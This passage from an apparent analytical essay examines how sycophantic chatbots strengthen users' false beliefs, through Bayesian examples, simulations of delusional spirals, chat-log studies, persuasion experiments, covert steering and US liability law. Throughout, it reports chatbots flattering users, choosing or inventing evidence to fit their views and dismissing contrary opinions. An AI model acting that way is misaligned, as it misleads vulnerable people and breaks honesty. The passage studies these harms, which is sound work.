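Someone who moves from 20 to 30 after advice of 60 has a weight of 0.25. The chatbot's tone made no significant difference overall, but participants hardly noticed the difference between the tones, so the experiment was a weak test. Participants who were unsure of their first judgement followed the caring chatbot's advice more than the neutral one's. Oleksa had not planned this comparison and the sample was small, but the result may be relevant to people who ask about unexplained symptoms, since they are often unsure of their own judgement. He also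 cites a review of more than 100 studies by Blut and colleagues, which found that human-like features reliably increase people's trust in robots and chatbots and their intention to use them. But most of those studies involved faces, voices and other outward features, and a user can return to a chatbot more often without believing each answer more.

In both label experiments, the chatbot argued against what people believed, which gave them a reason to examine its arguments. The reply to the woman agreed with her and contained almost no argument to examine. If it made her much more certain, she was responding to its apparent knowledge or its approval, and we can't infer which from the success of well-argued corrections.

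### When inviting trust creates a duty

Suppose a painter in white overalls is walking through a hospital when a patient mistakes him for a doctor and asks whether she can stop taking her tablets. He did nothing to invite her trust, and he can correct her by saying he is a painter. If he instead answers "I should think so", he has wronged her. Her mistake does not excuse him, because he knew about it and answered as if he were a doctor.

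Mistaken trust can therefore create a duty for someone who invites it, or who notices it and carries on as though it were deserved. A company that promotes its chatbot for health questions invites people to trust the chatbot's apparent knowledge. The company can learn from research such as that of Steyvers and colleagues that people may trust the chatbot too much, and from tests like Artificial Analysis's how often its models guess. The company then has to make the answers good enough to deserve that trust, or help users see which answers do not deserve it.

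The standing notice that a chatbot can make mistakes does not help users tell which answers to doubt, because it is the same for every answer. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people responded to doubt expressed about a particular answer. When the researchers matched the wording of the answers to the models' confidence, participants judged the answers more accurately, but they did not choose better answers themselves.

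The duty covers only the kind of trust that someone has invited or knowingly accepted. A man who picks his surgeon by reading a newspaper horoscope cannot fairly blame the newspaper, which did not offer the column as a guide to surgeons. A company whose chatbot plays a wizard in an adventure game owes little to a user who tries one of the wizard's cures, unless the company learns that many players do so. The duty also does not oblige anyone to become what the other person took them for. The painter only has to tell the patient that he can't help her. If a user thinks a chatbot loves her, its maker does not have to provide that love, but it should not let the chatbot confirm her mistake.

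The company owes this duty to the people it invited, because the duty comes from the invitation, and they are the ones who may complain. The woman can therefore have a complaint of her own even if no one spoke to her, which is part of what the speaker view was meant to explain. The campaign group invited her to trust only a general claim, but the company offered her a product that answered a question about her own headaches, and so invited her to rely on it for something much closer to a diagnosis.

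## How a conversation partner's agreement strengthens a belief

The woman already suspected that her meter was causing her headaches when she opened the chatbot, and its reply, "Yes, your suspicion makes sense", gave her no new facts about the meter. The reply could still make her surer, because agreement is often good evidence. If a neighbour who has never discussed it with her also blames his meter for his headaches, two people have reached the same conclusion separately, which is some evidence that they are right. But a neighbour who nods only because she looks upset gives her no further reason to believe it.

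Agreement of this kind is harder to recognise in a chatbot. Stanford University (2026), reporting on the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, notes that the models rarely told users outright that they were right and tended to express approval in neutral, academic language. One user asked whether it had been wrong to spend two years pretending to a girlfriend to be unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" but traced it to a "genuine desire" to understand the relationship apart from money. The reply sounds like an assessment, whereas a friend who took the user's side so readily would have sounded loyal. Cheng and colleagues report that participants described agreeing chatbots as objective about as often as they did disagreeing ones.

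### What three agreements are worth

The effect of a second opinion depends heavily on whether it is independent, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the woman thinks her suspicion has a 50 per cent chance of being right. She thinks the chatbot would say yes 80 per cent of the time if she is right and 20 per cent of the time if she is wrong. She asks three times, and it says yes each time.

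If each yes is an independent judgement, the chance of getting all three is 0.8³ = 0.512 if she is right and 0.2³ = 0.008 if she is wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

0.5 × 0.512 / (0.5 × 0.512 + 0.5 × 0.008) ≈ 0.98

A chatbot agrees three times with a user who began 50 per cent sure of a belief. If the probability of three yeses is 0.512 when she is right and 0.008 when she is wrong, she should now be about 98 per cent sure. But if the chatbot agrees with everyone, both probabilities are 1, and she should stay at 50 per cent.

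Now suppose she has heard that chatbots flatter people, and allows a 50 per cent chance that this one always agrees. The chance of three yeses is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.512 = 0.756 if she is right and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.008 = 0.504 if she is wrong. Her new estimate is

0.5 × 0.756 / (0.5 × 0.756 + 0.5 × 0.504) = 0.60

So she still becomes more confident in her belief, although her suspicion that the chatbot always agrees has also grown, from 50 to 79 per cent. If it does always agree, its answers are no evidence for her belief, yet they have raised her confidence by ten percentage points. Further agreement should make her more suspicious and less confident. After ten yeses in a row, her confidence should be down to about 53 per cent, because an honest adviser would probably have disagreed at least once.

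Repeated agreement may add no evidence even when the chatbot isn't flattering her. A chatbot with no bias towards her might form one judgement and repeat it however she words the question. Three yeses would then count for no more than one, which would raise her confidence to 80 per cent.

### Examples chosen to fit a guess

Chatbots can also reinforce a belief through the evidence they offer. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) considers a user who states a hypothesis and receives examples that the chatbot selected because they fit it. If she mistakes them for a fair sample of the world, each one makes her more confident, even without any wishful thinking.

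They also prove that such users learn nothing on average. Let d₀ be what a user knew at the start, h a hypothesis she might hold, and d₁ an example that the chatbot generated to fit whatever hypothesis she stated. Averaged over the hypotheses that users might state and the examples they might receive,

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

Across many users, then, the exchange doesn't change how popular each hypothesis is, but each user grows steadily more confident in whichever one they started with.

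Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people with a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind it, that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds, a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 showed them more sequences. Someone who guesses "each number goes up by two" learns nothing from 8-10-12, but 2-8-14 proves the guess wrong. When the sequences came from a random list, 29.5 per cent of participants found the rule. With the chatbot's default behaviour, only 5.9 per cent did, about as few as when the researchers told it to confirm people's guesses (8.4 per cent). The default chatbot also raised confidence about as much as a deliberately sycophantic one.

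The default chatbot's answers may not have been sycophantic, since 8-10-12 is an obvious sequence to follow 2-4-6. But they still misled the participants, and a chatbot can also mislead a user with a headache if it lists only symptoms that fit her theory.

Media can also echo a belief. Batista and Griffiths cite research in which people who wanted to learn about caffeine typed searches such as "caffeine health risks", got results with the same slant and did not notice it. A feed does something similar when it shows the woman more clips like those she has watched. But only a chatbot can support a suspicion that nobody else has had. The leaflet may be badly biased, but it does not echo her belief, because it would have blamed smart meters whatever she thought.

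### A simulated conversation

When a chatbot agrees with a user repeatedly over a long conversation, the small effects can build on one another. The Human Line Project, a support organisation, has recorded almost 300 cases in which people became dangerously confident of outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots, and some cases have led to lawsuits. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to test whether a chatbot's sycophancy could produce such confidence even in a user who reasons perfectly.

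Their example is vaccine safety, but the smart meter works equally well. The user starts out giving even odds to two possibilities, that the meter is harmless (which is true) and that it causes headaches (which is false). Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 60 per cent confident that the meter is to blame, there is a 60 per cent chance that she says so.
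2. The chatbot privately draws two findings that bear on the question. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing away from it. The chatbot does not know which possibility is true.
3. The chatbot reports one finding. With probability 1 − π, it picks one at random and reports it accurately. With probability π, it reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to invent it.
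4. The user revises her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

The parameter π measures sycophancy, from 0 for a chatbot that is always impartial to 1 for one that always panders. Each report for a possibility multiplies its odds by (3/5) / (2/5) = 1.5, so the first report against the meter raises her confidence from 50 to 60 per cent. Her confidence would pass 99 per cent once the reports against the meter outnumbered those for it by twelve. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each of 11 levels of π, and counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user became at least 99 per cent confident of the falsehood within 100 rounds.

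With an impartial chatbot, spirals were very rare, though an unlucky run of findings could still cause one. They were significantly more common at π = 0.1 and rose with π until half of all users spiralled at π = 1. The replies then don't depend on the truth at all, so users are as likely to become certain of the falsehood as of the truth.

Feedback drives the spiral. A report against the meter makes the user more likely to blame it in the next round, and a sycophantic chatbot then supplies another such report. To check whether the invented findings alone explained the effect, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made up findings at random, whatever the user thought. It misled some users too, but fewer than the sycophantic one did at every level of π above zero.

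### Why truthfulness and warnings are not enough

Stopping the chatbot from making things up reduced spirals in the simulation, but they still became more common as π rose, because a chatbot can pander by choosing which truths to mention. It could accurately tell the woman that other people have reported headaches after an installation, but leave out the tests that found no effect.

Both halves of this result follow from the model's numbers. A truthful chatbot can choose which view to support only when the two findings point in opposite directions, which happens in 48 per cent of rounds. If it always panders, a user who wrongly blames the meter hears support for her view 64 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent from an impartial chatbot. A user who correctly calls the meter harmless hears support 84 per cent of the time, so the truth keeps an advantage. But once a user is more than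 about 71 per cent confident of the falsehood, the next report is more likely to strengthen her belief than to weaken it.

Another remedy is to warn the user. Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot selects its replies, but has to work out during the conversation how sycophantic this one is. She spiralled much less often, but for values of π from 0.1 to 0.5, spirals remained significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. Above 0.5 the rate fell, because the user can tell that a chatbot is sycophantic when it nearly always agrees, as happened after ten yeses in the invented example. Combining the remedies did not eliminate spirals either. Truthful pandering misled informed users more than invention did, probably because selected facts are harder to detect than invented ones.

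A user can spiral into a false belief even while knowing that the chatbot may be sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues compare this to a known result in economics, that a prosecutor can raise the conviction rate by strategically choosing what evidence to present, even if the judge knows his strategy. Two real users also kept spiralling after they came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy. Eugene Torres, an accountant, had come to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery.

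The model leaves out most of what protects people in ordinary life. Its user never consults a doctor or relative, never loses interest, and discusses one yes-or-no question for up to 100 rounds. Chandra and colleagues chose the probabilities arbitrarily, though they report that other choices change the overall rates more than the pattern. They cite an estimate that current AI models are sycophantic in 50 to 70 per cent of replies, but it comes from a different kind of test and cannot simply be used as the value of π. The simulation therefore shows that sycophancy can cause spirals, but not how often it does. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, make the user more realistic by giving her biases and a liking for flattery. In their model, opinion can settle into either of two stable states, one of which is delusional.

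Chandra and colleagues conclude that we should not blame spiralling on lazy or irrational thinking. This needs qualifying for their unwarned user, who reasons perfectly but from the false premise that the chatbot is impartial. By Goldberg's test for instruments, she is at fault for assuming this only if she was not entitled to expect impartiality. The warned user has a better excuse. Her only failure is that she does not consult anyone else. She knows the chatbot may not be impartial and makes no mistakes in her reasoning, but she can still end up deluded.

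### The chat logs of 19 people

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* analyzes real conversations of this kind. The logs come from 19 people, found through a survey or the Human Line Project, who had suffered psychological harm that they or their families connected with chatbots. They contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o where the model is known. About half of the participants developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and about half discussed whether the chatbot was sentient. One participant took their own life while messaging the chatbot.

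The researchers read the logs and wrote 28 codes to classify what users and chatbots did. Six of these cover sycophancy: summarising the user's words, affirming their views, explaining away contrary evidence, saying that others admire the user, attributing grand significance to the user or their ideas, and claiming a unique bond with the user. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then applied the codes to every message.

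By this count, more than 70 per cent of chatbot messages were sycophantic when participants are weighted equally, though the study's introduction gives the share as more than 80 per cent. The chatbots attributed grand significance in 37.5 per cent of their messages. In one case, a user cited articles and the views of people they knew as evidence that the chatbot was not sentient. The chatbot dismissed these independent opinions, which are the kind that the simulated user lacks.

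The sycophancy category includes summaries of what the user said, which a good listener also gives, so not every message in it is flattery. The researchers checked 560 of the model's labelling decisions by hand and found moderate agreement with the model. But in the randomly drawn half of that sample, human raters confirmed only 19 of the 49 labels the model had applied, so some of the shares are probably too high.

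A more basic limit is that the researchers left out logs that showed no signs of delusion, so the study cannot show how often heavy chatbot use leads to delusion. It also has no comparison group. If chatbots flatter users who come to no harm just as much, the high share of sycophantic messages does not explain why these 19 people came to harm. The logs alone also cannot show whether the chatbot was leading the user or the user was leading the chatbot. Conversations tended to run longer after a chatbot had called the user's ideas momentous, but an excited user may both invite such praise and keep typing.

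### Experiments on sycophantic advice

Experiments can separate cause from effect, though so far mainly for milder harms. Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, people imagined themselves as the poster at fault in a Reddit quarrel and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, people talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a real quarrel from their past. Afterwards they rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or make amends. The table shows the difference in ratings between those who received approval and those who received disapproval, in points on a seven-point scale.

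| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own quarrel, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own quarrels, which they knew far more about than the chatbot did. But being half a point less willing to make amends is a noticeable change after a single conversation. In letters to the other person in the quarrel, 75 per cent of participants who had met with disapproval from the chatbot apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had met with approval.

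Neither a warm tone nor labelling the reply as written by a human or an AI made a significant difference to these judgements, although people trusted the reply more when they thought a human had written it. The adviser's approval did more to strengthen participants' belief that they were right when they considered the adviser more objective. Participants rated objectivity themselves, so this is only a correlation, but it is what we would expect if people treat agreement as an independent opinion.

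According to Cheng and colleagues, the disapproving chatbot in the live experiment had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The difference of 1.04 points therefore combines any confidence people gained from approval with any they lost from disapproval.

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared sycophantic and challenging chatbots with a neutral one that presented several perspectives without taking a side. For three weeks, 1,364 people in the United States either discussed personal matters with one of these chatbots or used none. Those with the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than those with the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than those with the neutral one. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people,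 a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make them blame the other person more than a neutral conversation did.

Disapproval may therefore account for a good part of the differences that Cheng and colleagues found. Another possible explanation is that people often read neutral replies as approval. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition for this reason, and Goldberg's rule that silence counts as acceptance would predict it. If a chatbot that merely lists perspectives already sounds like a mild yes, comparing it with one that agrees outright will understate the effect of agreement. The woman might take nearly as much encouragement from "there are several possible causes, including your meter" as from "your suspicion makes sense".

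### What friends would have said

Tappin objects more generally, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, that whether a sycophantic chatbot harms people depends on what they would have done without it. Doctors similarly test a new drug against the treatment patients would otherwise receive, because a drug that outperforms a placebo may be no better than an established treatment. Without a chatbot, most people would probably discuss a quarrel with a partner or friend rather than consult Reddit, an advice columnist or a chatbot told to condemn them. That partner or friend may flatter them even more than a sycophantic chatbot does.

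Others share this doubt. *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes a letter to *Science* in which the biologist Shaoshuai Meng points out that humans are also likely to be sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues mention co-rumination, in which teenage friends keep validating each other's worries until both are more anxious. If the woman's sister would have said "I always thought those meters were dodgy", the chatbot may have left her no worse off than her sister would have.

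In their reply to Meng, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues defend the comparison with disinterested strangers because many people regard AI as a neutral outside source. They accept that nobody yet knows how close friends would compare. Their defence fits the way agreement strengthens a belief. The woman has known her sister for years and can allow for her loyalty, so her sister's yes may move her very little. The same yes from a source she takes to be neutral can move her much further, so that source can do more harm even if it flatters her no more often than her sister does.

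Chatbots may also change what people would otherwise do. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who had discussed a problem with a sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they had talked it through enough than people who had used a neutral one. They also expected that it would take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand. Both effects were small. During the three-week study, participants with the sycophantic chatbot spent no less time with other people, but they were slightly less satisfied with that time, at 5.51 points out of 7 compared with 5.70. If a chatbot's agreement makes people feel that they need no second opinion, it removes the check that the simulated user lacked. Tappin himself notes that widespread chatbot use can change the alternatives, since the friend someone would have called may be busy with a chatbot too.

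Even where Tappin is right about harm, that tells us less about responsibility. A garage that passes a car with worn brakes has done the inspection badly, even if the owner's brother-in-law would have passed it too. The garage may owe less for an accident if the owner would have driven the car anyway. Similarly, the sister's likely answer bears on how much of the woman's delay in seeing a doctor the chatbot caused, but not on how careful the chatbot's answer was.

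## Measured effects of conversations, feeds and fixed messages

The chatbot's share in causing the woman's delay also depends on what the leaflet and the clips would have done without it. If a page of text would have convinced her just as well, a chatbot company has no more harm to answer for than a publisher whose leaflet reaches as many people. This matters most if responsibility rests with the companies, because their duty of care grows with the harm they can foresee.

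Researchers have often measured how far chatbots change people's opinions, and a few have compared conversation with a fixed text or a video. Nearly all these experiments concern politics, and the chatbot usually argues for a position the researchers assigned. The experiments therefore measure persuasion rather than belief reinforcement, but they can still indicate whether a chatbot's replies change opinions more than a text written in advance.

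### Conversation against a 200-word message

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison. Its three experiments tested how well 19 language models could persuade British adults to agree with one of 707 political positions. The experiments had 42,357 participants, and the usual figure of 76,977 counts some of them more than once. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of up to ten turns. Some instead read a 200-word persuasive message written by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5.

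A message from GPT-4o raised agreement by 6.1 points compared with a control group, and a conversation with GPT-4o raised it by 2.94 points more than the message did. With GPT-4.5, the message raised agreement by 6.9 points and conversation added 3.60. Conversation was therefore about 50 per cent more effective than the message. Hackenburg and colleagues report an advantage of 52 per cent for GPT-4.5 and 41 per cent for GPT-4o, though the GPT-4o figures above give 48 per cent.

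Conversation's advantage over the written message had almost disappeared when the researchers questioned the GPT-4o participants again a month later. The effect of conversation had fallen from 8.8 points to 3.2, or 36 per cent of its original size, while the effect of the written message had fallen from 6.1 points to 3.0. Both later estimates are uncertain by a point or more, so conversation may have kept a small lead. In a second round of GPT-4o conversations, 42 per cent of the effect of conversation remained.

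The timing could matter for the woman with the headaches. If she decides this evening whether to ring her doctor, the extra influence of a conversation comes at the worst moment, but if she decides next month, a leaflet might have influenced her just as much.

### Information or attention?

Conversation may have worked better at first because it contained more material. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, while most people can read 200 words in about one minute. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the claims that a fact-checker could test. Across the eight persuasion strategies they compared, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. The most successful strategy, offering plenty of facts and evidence, moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

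Deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the other person's views before arguing, was one of the less successful strategies and did worse than the bare instruction. Of the strategies tested, it most resembles attentive conversation, so it should have done better if people changed their minds because someone seemed to be listening to them.

Information may not explain the whole advantage, however. The conversations contained 5.6 checkable claims on average. At 0.30 points each, these would account for only about 1.7 of the 2.94 points that conversation added, even if the written message had contained no claims. This calculation is rough because it leaves out arguments that nobody can fact-check, and because the 0.30 figure comes from comparing conversations with one another, not with written messages. But the time people spent or the way the model responded to them may also have had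 some effect.

Information and responsiveness are also hard to separate. Suppose the woman objects that her neighbour has the same meter and feels fine, and the chatbot answers that some people are more sensitive than others. She has received a claim (a false one, in this case), but she received it because of what she had just said. A leaflet could include the same claim, but its author would have to guess readers' objections, and every reader would have to read all the answers. Researchers could test how much the exchange itself adds by having a second group read the first group's conversations. The second group would receive the same claims, but the chatbot would not be replying to them.

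Fact-checking rated 81 per cent of the claims accurate overall, but the share fell in the most persuasive conditions. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it was 62 per cent when the model was told to concentrate on facts and 78 per cent otherwise. The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims, since another model became no more persuasive when told to make things up. Most participants could hardly have checked so many claims in nine minutes. A company that makes its chatbot more persuasive in this way can foresee that users will believe some of the false claims.

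### When the arguments stay the same

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for conversation. In two experiments in the United States, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on school teaching with 1,819, GPT-4 argued against what participants thought, or in either direction if they were neutral. It did so in one of four ways:

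- a single general message
- a single message fitted to the person's background and views
- a six-turn conversation in which it argued directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which it offered no new arguments and asked questions to help people persuade themselves

Most of these moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 per cent of the scale, and neither conversation nor tailoring did significantly better than the general message. The motivational interview was often the weakest, and it had no significant effect on opinions about immigration.

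Differences in design could explain the disagreement with Hackenburg and colleagues. Argyle and colleagues wanted to isolate the effect of interaction, so they checked that the core arguments were much the same in all four conditions. Their conversations also lasted only a few minutes at most. In the British experiments, the models could keep adding new material for as long as participants stayed. If much of the benefit of conversation comes from that material, the benefit should be smaller when the arguments stay the same, as Argyle and colleagues found.

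The American experiments could also have missed a modest advantage for conversation, because they could reliably detect only differences of more than about 1.5 points. In Britain, conversation increased GPT-4o's effect by 48 per cent. The same increase on effects of 2.5 to 4 points would be a difference of 1.2 to 1.9 points. The two sets of results are therefore closer than their conclusions suggest.

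*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) compared how persuasive models and humans were. The models' persuasiveness relative to humans did not differ significantly between the eight cases with single messages and the four with conversations, but this compares the two formats only indirectly.

### Conversation against video

Among fixed media, video may rival a chatbot more closely than a leaflet does. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) compared a chatbot with a three-minute video in which a teacher described talented students who could not afford college because of their immigration status. On a five-point scale of support for immigrants' access to education and benefits, the chatbot moved people by 0.36 points and the video by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and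 0.20. In a second experiment, on three political issues, the chatbot was no more persuasive than campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

Newer models have since outperformed standard campaign advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, March 2026) reports this result from two experiments with 19,145 people and seven leading models. The Claude models were the most persuasive. These results do not show that conversation gives the models their advantage, because a better model could presumably write a better advertisement too.

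### What personal information adds

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested personalisation. In some conversations, they gave the model the participant's initial rating and stated reasons for it. In others, they also gave it details such as age, education and party, and had either trained it to use them or trained a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than one point.

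This is a small gain from a great deal of personal information, and it fits the finding by Argyle and colleagues that a tailored message did no better than a general one. But both conditions here were conversations, so even a model given no information about a participant at the start could respond to what the participant said. The result therefore shows that giving the model someone's age and party adds little once she can speak for herself, not that fitting a reply to the person makes no difference.

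A detailed profile of the woman might therefore make a company only slightly better at persuading her, because she told the chatbot herself when her headaches began.

### When the chatbot argues for what people already think

In the British experiments, the models argued for their assigned position whether or not the participant already held it. Conversations moved participants by 9.4 points on average, but those who had disagreed at the start moved by 15.2, so the rest must have moved less. Part of the reason is that someone who starts at 90 out of 100 can gain only ten points. Agreement ratings can also miss reinforcement, because a person can become surer of an opinion without agreeing with it more strongly.

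*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes a more direct test. The researchers instructed an AI to strengthen or weaken participants' stated views on issues such as housing, immigration and economic policy, or to discuss something other than politics. The political conversations reduced participants' confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but the researchers found no evidence that the AI could increase it.

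This seems to conflict with the sycophancy experiments, in which agreement made people surer that they had been right in a quarrel. The difference may be that people have usually heard the arguments for their own political side many times, so a chatbot that repeats them adds little, whereas an unfamiliar objection can unsettle them. The woman's suspicion is only a few weeks old and concerns her own body. No party, newspaper or circle of friends has already told her she is right, so hearing a chatbot agree even once could affect her more than it would a lifelong opponent of immigration. This is conjecture, but it is a reason not to apply the political result to health.

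### Eight weeks of covert steering

In most of these experiments, researchers asked participants to discuss a topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, examined what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and 3,160 registered voters in three American states used it for four weeks before the experiment began.

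The researchers then divided these people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular state payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, people in one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

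Covert steering moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, with a margin of error that included zero. The open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive measure that combined three questions, covert steering had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation had an effect of 0.36.

The hidden instructions had few opportunities to influence people. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4 per cent of the conversations, and 40 per cent of the people it was meant to steer never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. When the chatbot did raise basic income, the relevant sentences totalled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

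Even among people who encountered the argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, so rarity does not fully explain the gap. Timing probably explains some of the rest, since the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. If that effect had faded to about 40 per cent of its original size, as the effects in Britain did within a month, it would have been about 0.14 standard deviations, twice the covert effect. A passing remark in a conversation about something else seems to persuade people less than a discussion of the subject itself.

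A sycophantic chatbot could have a larger effect. A company that wants to promote basic income has to wait for a relevant conversation, but a chatbot that tends to agree can do so whenever a user states an opinion. The woman brought up her meter herself, and the whole reply was about it. The commercial incentives also differ. Users of the covertly steered chatbot found it slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it, whereas participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues were more willing to return to a chatbot that took their side.

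### Experiments on feeds

Feeds influence people through many small exposures, so researchers usually change what someone sees for days or months and then ask about their opinions. In 2023, researchers working with Meta published several such experiments from the 2020 American election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds instead of ranked ones. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but after three months their political attitudes had not changed significantly.

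A companion study by Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, comes closer to testing reinforcement. For three months, the researchers reduced what 23,377 users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. If such posts were sustaining people's beliefs, seeing fewer of them should have weakened those beliefs, but none of eight measures of attitude changed detectably. However, three months may be too short to undo the effect of years, and participants still saw most of the like-minded posts they would otherwise have seen.

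Later experiments have had more mixed results. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that resembled YouTube and slanted its recommendations for some of nearly 9,000 participants, but this had little effect on their policy views (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*). Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) found a clearer effect on X (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*). For ten days, they moved posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms up or down the feeds of 1,256 users. This shifted users' feelings towards the other party by more than 2 points on a 100-point scale.

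*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), suggests why the Facebook experiments may have missed an effect of ranking. Over seven weeks in 2023, users who switched from a chronological feed to X's ranked feed moved towards more conservative positions on some issues, but users who switched the other way did not move back. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the ranking stopped. An experiment that only turns a ranking off can therefore find no effect even if the ranking changed people's opinions when they first used it.

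So a feed can have a lasting influence without telling users they are right. If the woman watches three clips about meters and follows the people who made them, their next clips will reach her whether or not she asks another question. A chatbot's reply may influence her more that day, but she has to go back to the chatbot to get another.

### The effects side by side

To make the results comparable, the table shows each average shift as a percentage of the length of its scale. For example, a move of 0.36 on a scale from 1 to 5 is 9 per cent of the distance from one end to the other.

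| Study | What people received | Shift at the end | Shift later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Conversation with GPT-4o | 8.8 | 3.2 after a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 200-word message by GPT-4o | 6.1 | 3.0 after a month |
| Argyle and colleagues | One message or a six-turn conversation | 2.5 to 4 in most cases | Not measured |
| Chen and colleagues (2025) | Conversation with a chatbot | 9 | 5 after five weeks |
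| Chen and colleagues (2025) | Three-minute video | 9 | 5 after five weeks |
| Velez and colleagues | One openly persuasive conversation | 12 | Not measured |
| Velez and colleagues | Eight weeks of covert steering | 1 | Not measured |
| Nyhan and colleagues | A third less like-minded content for three months | None detected | Not measured |
| Piccardi and colleagues | More or less partisan hostility for ten days | Just over 2 | Not given |

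The 21 points that Velez and colleagues report for the open conversation measure how many people switched between supporting and not supporting the payment. The average opinion moved by only 12 per cent of the scale, which is not far from the shifts in the other conversations.

Only rows from the same study allow a fair comparison between a conversation and a medium. The Facebook and X experiments changed part of a feed that people were already using, while the chatbot experiments gave people an argument they might never have sought out. Piccardi and colleagues measured feelings about a party, not belief in a claim. The topics also differ, and opinions on basic income are probably easier to change than opinions on immigration. None of these figures measures the effect of a chatbot agreeing with someone who already suspects her meter, because the researchers chose what each chatbot or message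 would argue for, whereas the woman chose it herself.

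## Speaker, publisher or product in American law

If the woman with the headaches sued in an American court, the judge would first have to classify what persuaded her. The leaflet is the campaign group's own speech. The clips are other people's speech, arranged by the feed company. The chatbot's reply could count as the chatbot company's speech, as someone else's, or as the output of a defective product. Each classification has different rules about who can sue and what they must prove.

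### From the telegraph to Section 230

Suppose the leaflet also falsely claims that the electricity company hid evidence against its meters, and the company sues for defamation (harming someone's reputation with a false statement). American courts have traditionally held some of those who spread such a claim to stricter standards than others. The group that wrote the leaflet is liable, and so is a newspaper that reprints it, because publishers choose what they print. A bookshop that stocks the leaflet is a distributor, liable only if it knew or had reason to know that the contents were defamatory. A telegraph company that transmits the text is a carrier and is hardly ever liable.

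Judge Paul Matey explains this scale in a separate opinion in *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc* (Shwartz, 2024). Companies that transmitted messages had little control over them and rarely knew enough to recognise a harmful one. A telegraph operator who sends "John is a crook" cannot tell whether John is honest. A company that did know a message was harmful could be liable. The scale depends on control and knowledge, much like the duty of care that Voinea and colleagues defend.

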